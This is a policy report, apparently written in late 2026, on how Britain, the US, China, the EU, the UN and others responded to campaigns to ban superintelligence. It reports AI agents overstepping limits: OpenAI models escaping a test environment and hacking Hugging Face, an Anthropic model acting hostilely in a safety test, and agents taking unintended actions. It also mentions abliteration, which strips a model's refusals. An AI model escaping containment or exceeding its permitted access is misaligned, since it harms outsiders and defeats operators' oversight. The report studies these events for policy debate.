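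Lloyd told the peers that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and that a £15 million fund was supporting research on keeping AI under control. She did not say whether the government would seek a moratorium. She argued that Britain would be safest as a leader in developing and using AI, because it matters who builds and influences the models. Sobel's bill, by contrast, is based on the belief that a country gains no security by building superintelligence.

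On 3 February Luciana Berger asked when the government expected AI to surpass human abilities. Lord Leong said some experts thought this could happen by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security, according to Hansard (2026). Eight days earlier Lloyd had questioned whether superintelligence was achievable. When Berger asked for a date for regulation, Leong said, "We will legislate where necessary," and added that any law must not stifle innovation. In January the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones had complained that 18 months after Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation, there had not even been a consultation.

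### Ministers after the summer's incidents

By September Andy Burnham was prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, attended Cabinet. They faced a more concrete problem than their predecessors had, because in July OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also challenged the appointment of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called holding both roles a clear conflict of interest.

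Narayan (2026) answered some of the concern about safety in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September. Narayan told MPs that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. The operators had typically set a task and left the agent to work for hours or days. Narayan also cited tests by the institute, which found that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of this trend.

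The statement shows that the government's view of the technology had changed considerably since January, when ministers spoke mostly of risks that might emerge, but that its view of Britain's interests had changed much less. Narayan wanted a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on frontier AI.

Sobel introduced his bill for a ban the next day, and on 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of it. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement and to build "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a threat to national and international security. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

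Zac Goldsmith, one of the signatories, also submitted a written question that day, asking what the government was discussing with other countries about international regulation to limit the dangers of superintelligence. The Foreign Office's answer of 28 September, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not mention superintelligence or any talks about it. The Foreign Office restated the policy of regulating most AI at the point of use and described how the AI Security Institute shares information with its counterparts abroad. Britain chairs their network, which includes the US, the EU and France. The network could one day help to verify a treaty, but its members work on measuring AI rather than deciding what to prohibit.

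Ministers were meanwhile keeping their options open. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had written to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the previous week, enclosed an article he had published in The Times, and told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This vagueness probably reflected disagreement within the government. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

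### What the committees recommended

Select committees examine government policy and publish recommendations. Ministers have to reply, usually within two months, but they can reject the recommendations. Committee members come from several parties and have to agree on a text, so their reports tend to be more cautious than a campaigner's speech and harder for ministers to dismiss.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The report's summary concentrates on harms that people already suffer, such as sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason. The committee wanted a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee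 calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). It made 20 recommendations, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

In its report, the committee found that powerful developers can pass legal liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems, and it wanted developers to have their own duty to prevent harm. This matters to the campaign against superintelligence because it would depart from the policy of regulating AI at the point of use, and a licensing system for frontier AI would require the same change. The committee was also willing to recommend an outright ban when it could identify a specific practice and the people it hurts, which campaigners against superintelligence cannot yet do.

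Byrne's committee came closer to their concerns. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Several of them concern exactly what the campaigners want to control:

- The state has no legal right to examine a model before its release.
- Controls are insufficient on how companies train models, contain them and use them internally before release.
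- Developers do not have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.
- Nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment.
- Safeguards are insufficient for releases that cannot be undone, such as open weights.

The second gap is the most important for preventing superintelligence, because a rule on products sold to the public would come too late to stop automated AI research inside a company. The gap on legal access affects the AI Security Institute, Britain's best-known contribution to AI safety, which depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's access has been under threat.

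To close the gaps, the committee suggested combining five approaches: specific laws against known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. These do not include a ban on superintelligence. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading models come from companies based in the US and China, beyond the reach of British law. Alongside the report, it asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention, the closest any committee came to the campaigners' request for a treaty.

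Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats. The report therefore brought the demand for binding rules to two parties where ControlAI's campaign was weak. It argued that safety would make people trust AI and adopt it faster, which suits a government intent on growth but does not help someone who wants Britain to give up a profitable technology altogether.

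### Ben Lake's debate

Backbenchers kept asking for more than the committees did. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and an early supporter of ControlAI's campaign, secured time in the Commons to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, restrictions on developing superintelligence, and an international agreement. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported on 26 October that Lake would speak that evening.

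The debate probably did not take place then. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described it as forthcoming on 18 November, and the new date was 19 November. MPs had already debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, according to Westminster Brief, so Lake's was at most the first Commons debate devoted to restricting the most advanced systems. The Lords had held two such debates in January.

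A backbench debate, like Sobel's bill, makes the government state its position. The new date for Lake's debate was the day after Byrne's committee had listed what that position lacked.

### The prime minister's statement of 30 November

The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, questions the prime minister a few times a year. At its session on 30 November, Byrne asked Burnham about companies that were beginning to use AI to improve AI without people in the loop. Burnham had prepared an answer and wanted the day to mark "the start of a new conversation about AI".

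The day before, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had received a four-page letter on the growing risks of AI from the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The government published it that afternoon. Burnham read two passages aloud, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In them, the institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It did not know how far the process would go, or whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

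The directors also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An official British body thus accepted a central premise of the campaign, that developers do not know how to control what they are trying to build. The directors were much less sure than the campaigners about what would follow.

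Burnham used stronger language than they did. He told the committee that "we're at the tipping point" where AI could become a technology that causes significant harm. As evidence, he said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and AI tools appeared to have enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The figure is alarming, but it may partly reflect organisations getting better at recognising AI's involvement. It is also evidence of criminals and hostile states misusing AI, not of AI escaping control.

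He proposed four principles as the basis for international agreement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), they appear as "guardrails":

1. People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong, and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested to the committee that these experts might work inside the AI companies.
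4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for uses such as science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Byrne welcomed the principles, which he thought echoed his committee's report, but asked whether the companies would accept them. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the AI companies had told him that intervention was needed. He attributed his statement to those conversations, to the AI Security Institute and to discussions with other leaders.

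### Which demands the principles meet

By then, campaigners had given the government a fairly complete list of requests through Fairfax's speech, the statement that ControlAI's supporters signed, Sobel's amendment and the September letter. Burnham's announcement met few of them in full.

| What campaigners asked for | What the government offered on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Public recognition that superintelligence could cause extinction | A warning of a "dangerous tipping point" and of losing control |
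| A ban on developing superintelligence in Britain | No ban |
| Limits on automated AI research | A warning that it could escape human direction, but no limit |
| Proof of safety before a model is trained or released | Independent checks, with no legal duty to pass them |
| Binding regulation of the most powerful models | No AI bill |
| Power to shut down dangerous systems | A principle that people can step in, but no new legal power |
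| An international agreement | A G20 compact on AI safety, planned for 2027 |

The campaigners' biggest advance was on automated AI research. In January ministers had wanted to regulate how people use AI, but Burnham was now worried about how companies develop it. He singled out automated research, the precursor that ControlAI, MIRI and Congressman Casar fear most. His principle that humans must always retain control could justify a rule like the one in Sobel's bill, which would require a person to approve each main stage of the research, but he did not propose one.

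His first principle could even justify a prohibition. If developers may build only AI that people can control, and if the AI Security Institute has no reliable proof that its methods will work on more powerful systems, then nobody should build superintelligence until such proof exists. This is close to the safety condition in the Statement on Superintelligence. But Burnham did not say who would decide whether a system is controllable, whether they would decide before or after it was built, or what would happen to a company that failed. Without those details, a company that releases a powerful model and monitors it carefully could also meet the principle. Campaigners could usefully press ministers on what Britain would do about a developer that cannot show it can control its AI.

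The government could do little, since it could neither demand access to a model nor halt its deployment. But Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours. His office announced one amendment, which would commit ministers to review whether government services should come under the new rules. The announcement did not include the shutdown powers that Sobel and then Clement-Jones had tried to add to the bill.

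Most of the other domestic measures would help Britain detect and withstand AI-related harm. The Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. Burnham also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, and his office promised a national cyber defence plan for 9 December. None of these measures would stop a company from building superintelligence, though campaigners have no reason to oppose them.

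The fourth principle might restrict open-weight releases. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors and not make them available to bad ones. Read strictly, that would rule out the open release of any seriously dangerous model, but Burnham did not draw that conclusion. A British rule also would not bind the Chinese developers whose open-weight models Byrne's committee had singled out as a concern.

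### Plans for the G20

Burnham's most ambitious commitment was to the Manchester Compact, an agreement he wants G20 members to sign at their summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The AI Security Institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency, and other countries could draw on the institute's expertise. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he decided to chair himself. He had already spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

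This partly meets the request in the September letter, whose signatories wanted Burnham to use the presidency to pursue an agreement. It also fits PauseAI's expectation that negotiations would begin at a summit. But the campaigners wanted the agreement to prohibit superintelligence, and Burnham's four principles would permit it if people could keep it under control.

A compact agreed at the G20 would also probably not be legally binding, because the G20 has no machinery for making treaties and its leaders usually issue non-binding declarations. Byrne's committee was asking about a convention that states would ratify and that could include inspections. A declaration could still lead to a convention if leaders used it to open formal negotiations.

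The G20 includes both the United States and China, which a coalition of middle powers would lack. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both countries on board. Burnham seems to have had Washington in mind when he presented his principles as "global guardrails", since he credited the word to Trump. But in September Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The other members could go ahead without the US, as they did in November 2025 when they adopted a declaration at the Johannesburg summit, which the Americans boycotted, but a compact on AI would achieve far less without the US.

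The timetable may be the greatest difficulty. Burnham said that the decisive choices would have to be made in this period, and that AI able to improve itself without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months. The compact would not be ready to sign until almost a year after he spoke, and governments would then need more time to write it into law. If a company fully automates its research before then, the G20's agreement that humans must stay in control will come after the point at which Burnham fears they could lose it.

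## How had the United States, China and other governments responded by December 2026?

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China supported a prohibition on superintelligence or even a pause, and Burnham's compact would achieve little without them. That autumn, 24 other countries signed at least one of two declarations on frontier AI. Their leaders wanted tests, incident reports and perhaps a new international institution, but they did not ask for a ban.

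### The United States

In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. President Trump replied on Truth Social, his social network, that the threat to human existence was a "hoax", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. He compared people who think AI will kill everyone with those who had warned about global warming, according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. That comparison is about the people giving the warning and leaves open whether developers can control what they are building. Trump promised to watch the technology closely but said "we're going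 to encourage it, not rein it in," the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Trump also announced that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. If the term covers every chatbot, voters may think a ban on superintelligence means a ban on all AI, which is awkward for the campaigners.

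The administration has still put pressure on the companies, however. In the post about the hoax, Trump claimed criminal and regulatory power over AI developers and singled out Amodei. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Roytburg writes that the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. The government can therefore hold back a model, but China could not rely on a power that the president uses at his discretion. A treaty partner would need a published limit and some way to check that American companies were keeping to it.

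The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures for frontier models in general. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for evaluating these models and giving the government early access to them.

### Congress and the states

Members of Congress have been somewhat more receptive. No Republican joined Sanders and Casar when they introduced their ban, but several had worked with Democrats on narrower bills. Josh Hawley co-sponsored the bill on assessing advanced AI, and Ted Lieu worked with a Republican on his kill switch bill. Transformer praised a broader AI bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, but doubted that it would get far.

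Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. His call is notable because members of that committee mostly discuss how to compete with China. Inspections are also the hardest part of any treaty to negotiate, and two governments could begin them without agreeing on a ban.

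Several US states have acted on their own. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar one. Neither law limits what a company may build. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI, and Florida and eight other states have since gone to court.

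The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, but a Californian ban would disrupt the industry more than a British one because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Companies could avoid part of a Californian ban by moving researchers to Texas, much as Google could respond to a British ban by moving its London staff to California.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

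Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These were modest results, which *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) lists alongside a Chinese promise to buy American coal and the loan of two pandas to an American zoo.

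Trump and Xi had both rebuffed recent calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". His statement is hard to reconcile with the announcement of a new channel, but it suggests the Americans did not think they had conceded much.

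The White House said that Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's report on the visit still used "artificial intelligence".

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel adds a way to explain accidents quickly, which could prevent a crisis. If an American system broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Beijing might otherwise take it for a deliberate attack.

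A channel like this doesn't necessarily lead to a treaty. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, but they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. Trump and Xi announced no negotiations on limiting AI. Even the gradual path that Scher and colleagues sketch would have each government give notice of large training runs, while an incident channel requires no disclosure until something has gone wrong.

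### China

During the visit Xi said that AI must develop under human control. Campaigners can quote this, but it is not new. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, already included the principle that AI should always remain under human control. Taken seriously, that principle would rule out building any system that nobody knows how to control. Xi did not draw that conclusion, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba openly pursue superintelligence.

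On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Since 2023 China has required companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, but those rules mainly concern the services' output to users. Standards for the whole life cycle would normally cover training too. Training standards would give Chinese officials experience of inspecting developers, which they would need under any treaty, but developers that met the standards could still build more capable models.

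The strongest Chinese statement came later that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

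The essay's publication in a party journal is good evidence that people close to the leadership take extinction seriously enough to print the argument, but it is weaker evidence about policy because it does not commit the government to anything. China had also not joined the declaration on frontier AI that more than 20 leaders published in September.

China might gain from a halt because its developers trail the American ones, and a treaty like MIRI's would remove the risk that the United States reaches superintelligence first. China would have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. It may find this hard to accept, though it has let international inspectors into its chemical plants since the 1990s. American sceptics would suspect Beijing of wanting only to slow its rival. China could answer them by offering verifiable limits on its own developers, but none of its statements that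 autumn offered any.

### The September call

While Trump and Xi prepared to meet, a group of other leaders was already organising. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Mark Carney of Canada to ask him to join, and Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada was in, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

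Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the resulting statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. Leaders from 20 countries signed it, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They wanted companies to submit their models to mandatory tests before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

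That last request is the closest any group of governments had come to creating the institutions a treaty would need. An institution that can verify compliance and respond when thresholds are crossed has most of what MIRI's technical body would need. But the leaders asked only to explore it, and they did not say what states should do after convening. The call does not mention superintelligence, a pause or a ban.

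The 20 signatories also fall short of the 20% of world output and 20% of world population that ControlAI and Conjecture's coalition would need. By a rough count, they have 15% of the output and 6% of the population. Adding Britain, France and Japan would raise their share of output to about 25%, but their share of population to only about 9%.

### Canada

ControlAI says it has testified to four Canadian parliamentary committees, two in each house. Much of the discussion of extinction took place in the House of Commons ethics committee, which began studying the challenges of AI and its regulation in autumn 2025. Malo Bourgon of MIRI spoke to a House committee in 2025. The ethics committee heard Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, on 26 January 2026 (Canadian House of Commons, 2026). At its next meeting, it heard Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of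 Life Institute, Montreal computer scientist David Krueger, and the privacy commissioner (openparliament.ca). Andrea Miotti of ControlAI also appeared before the committee.

The campaign reached Canada's Senate on 15 April, when Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's work in the United States, spoke by video to the committee on transport and communications (Senate of Canada, 2026). The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) reported that a Senate witness that month urged the federal government to ban superintelligence to protect democracy and prevent human extinction.

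Canadian lawmakers heard the argument at these sessions but did not necessarily accept it. Three of the four witnesses at the ethics committee's second January session worked for or with groups that want strict limits on superintelligence. Krueger has also endorsed ControlAI's Canadian statement. To test the case for a ban, a committee would have to hear from someone who thinks the danger is small.

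Other committees took a broader view. The House industry committee finished its hearings on 16 June and planned to report in the autumn, according to Giuliani (2026), but it was studying AI in Canadian industry, including defence and public trust. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the page for the human rights committee's study, begins with AI's promise for the Canadian economy. The government has 120 days to respond to a House committee report if the committee formally requests a response, so a report from autumn 2026 might not get one until 2027.

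Carney has signed a call for an institution that could verify compliance, but he has not signed on to the prohibition that ControlAI's Canadian statement demands. The campaign has some support outside his Liberal Party. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* names four Conservative MPs among the signatories.

Carney has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates bank regulation and which he once chaired. That board has no legal power over its members, who adopt its standards because they negotiated them and because other members review what they do. A similar body for AI could start work much sooner than a treaty organisation, but it could not force a government to stop a training run.

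### Germany, France and the European Union

Germany's government supports international oversight and has taken no public position on banning superintelligence. Its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed the September call. ControlAI has only just begun its work in the German parliament. Its one listed supporter there in the spring of 2026, Matthias David Mieves, is a Social Democrat whose party governs in coalition with Merz's. His signature is useful for getting meetings, but it is almost no evidence of what the Bundestag's 630 members think.

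France has been more active but also more ambivalent. It arranged the UN Security Council's session on AI in September, but it was not among the first signatories of the call, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that governments must be able to audit the models they use. He acknowledged a race to build frontier AI and said France intended to take part. France is home to Mistral, one of Europe's leading AI developers, and a halt would end its chance of catching up.

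The European Union has the strongest relevant law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in this category. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by ordering a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The act also bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring. The Commission reviews the list of banned uses every year, so campaigners could ask it to propose adding the development of superintelligence.

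EU leaders spent most of their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November, on competitiveness. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports von der Leyen's plans for seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion. She also said that Europe needs at least €500 billion to become technologically independent. She had signed the September call weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible if the aim is safe European frontier AI, but they are hard to reconcile with a ban on frontier AI.

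### The Paris Call

Macron hosted the next attempt at a common position on 9 November. Around 50 people, including Altman and Amodei, took part in the talks at the Élysée Palace, many by video. They produced a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

Six countries signed the Paris declaration at first: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The declaration stayed open, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign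 Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Germany was not listed either. Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call had signed in Paris.

The signatories made three main commitments. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, covering misuse and loss of control. They agreed to hold everyone in the AI industry responsible according to their role, which for developers means following national authorities' safety standards. They also agreed to share information about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

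The developers' most useful promise for campaigners is to have mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which would cover automated AI research. But each company decides when to use its mechanism. The promise also covers only operations within the company's control, so it cannot apply to open weights that other people have downloaded.

The declaration is cautious about open weights. The developers acknowledge the risk of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration" (editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests), but they also want to preserve the benefits of publishing weights. Mistral, which publishes weights, and Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models, both signed, and probably neither would have accepted a stricter text.

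In other respects the Paris text is weaker than the September call. The leaders had asked in September for mandatory testing before deployment, but in Paris developers agreed only to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. The September call had also raised the idea of an international institution, while the Paris text speaks only of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Much of the difference is probably because governments wrote the September call alone, while the Paris text needed the companies' signatures. The version published in Ottawa also omits "verification" from a list of urgent priorities, although the French and Dutch versions include it.

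CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. It also has no deadline or penalty. The promise to follow national safety standards will have little effect in countries that have not set any. Campaigners could press those governments to write standards, because a government that has promised to oversee compliance with standards has a reason to write some.

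### The United Nations

On 23 September the Security Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, Altman and Amodei, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and agreements promoting AI that is safe by design. None of these proposals would ban superintelligence, although Altman's condition would come close if someone other than the company judged the evidence.

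The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, supports a form of restraint, and told the General Assembly in September that the world should prepare for the "responsible pacing" of AI. A new report from the UN's scientific panel on AI had warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. On 23 November he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

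Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so the job of pressing governments to meet the deadline will fall to his successor, who cannot compel them. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and the General Assembly's resolutions on such matters do not bind states. The General Assembly can still start treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the ban on nuclear weapons, but the countries that matter most could stay away, as the nuclear powers did.

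Campaigners welcomed the UN speeches cautiously. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, was glad that leaders had called for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent and required practical solutions. The table compares the campaigners' demands with what governments and the UN's leadership had offered.

| Government or body | Ban on superintelligence | Pause | Licensing or testing | Power to shut AI down | International talks |
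|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects | Rejects | Voluntary testing | No general law; a bill with sponsors from both parties | Dialogue and incident channel with China; rejects global control |
| China | No proposal | Rebuffs calls to slow down | Registration of many public AI services | Can suspend public services | Dialogue and incident channel with the US |
| Canada | No commitment | No commitment | Wants mandatory tests before deployment | Companies' promise in the Paris Call | Wants to explore an international institution |
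| Germany | No commitment | No commitment | EU rules; wants mandatory tests before deployment | Through the EU | Wants to explore an international institution |
| France | No commitment | No commitment | EU rules; wants the capacity to audit models | Through the EU; companies' promise in the Paris Call | Hosted the Paris Call |
| European Union | Bans some uses of AI, not superintelligence | No commitment | Legal duties for the most capable models, but no licence | Can order a model off the European market | Commission president signed the September call |
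| UN secretary-general | No call for one | Wants "responsible pacing" | Wants independent oversight | No power of his own | Wants a global framework within a year |

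## How much of the change in 2026 was the campaigns' doing?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, ControlAI had been approaching British lawmakers for 19 months. In the ten weeks after OpenAI admitted the break-in, Alex Sobel introduced a British ban on superintelligence, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced an American one, and the leaders of 20 countries called for mandatory tests of frontier models. Campaigners had asked for much of this long before the break-in, but news of it also reached lawmakers who had never met a campaigner.

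### The order of events

In mid-July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and were responsible. Ahmed reported that the agent had been loose for about a week before the company noticed. Also in July, an Anthropic model took hostile actions against outsiders during a UK AI Security Institute test, and 1,134 employees of AI companies joined a call for the industry to pace its development.

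In September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), he said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, agreed with him and put the risk at more than 10% within ten years. A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the first of his two essays on slowing down.

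| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | ControlAI starts writing to British lawmakers |
| December 2025 | More than 100 have signed its statement |
| January 2026 | The House of Lords holds two short debates on superintelligence |
| 18 March | Sobel proposes the shutdown amendment |
| May | ControlAI reaches 125 signatures and has a draft of its British ban |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models hacked Hugging Face |
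| 23 July | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announce the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress |
| 3 September | Sanders announces a US ban |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces the British ban |
| By 11 September | Coxon resigns and Hubinger backs his warning |
| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers write in support of Sobel's bill |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 21 September | Leaders of 20 countries call for mandatory testing |
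| 30 November | Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's proposal for capability limits and Andy Burnham's statement to MPs all appear |

### What the dates can show

If briefings caused the change, support should have grown before July, mainly among lawmakers whom campaigners had met, and the new bills should resemble the campaigners' drafts. If the incidents caused it, there should have been little change before July, people with no link to the campaigns should have reacted as well, and their proposals should address what went wrong in the incidents.

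The British record up to July is evidence that the campaigns contributed to the change. ControlAI was involved in the signatures, the Lords debates and the shutdown amendment, all of which came before the breach. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI also set out the demand for a treaty before the breach, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (24 June 2026).

But signatures were coming in more slowly by then, and the breach did not immediately speed them up. Nine days after OpenAI's admission, the total was still "more than 125". Luciana Berger, the peer who speaks for the campaign, told Ahmed she could not believe how far she had to scroll through the news to find reports of the attack. Public concern surged about seven weeks after the admission, when tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. People seem to have reacted more to insiders' warnings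 about how bad things could get than to the breach itself.

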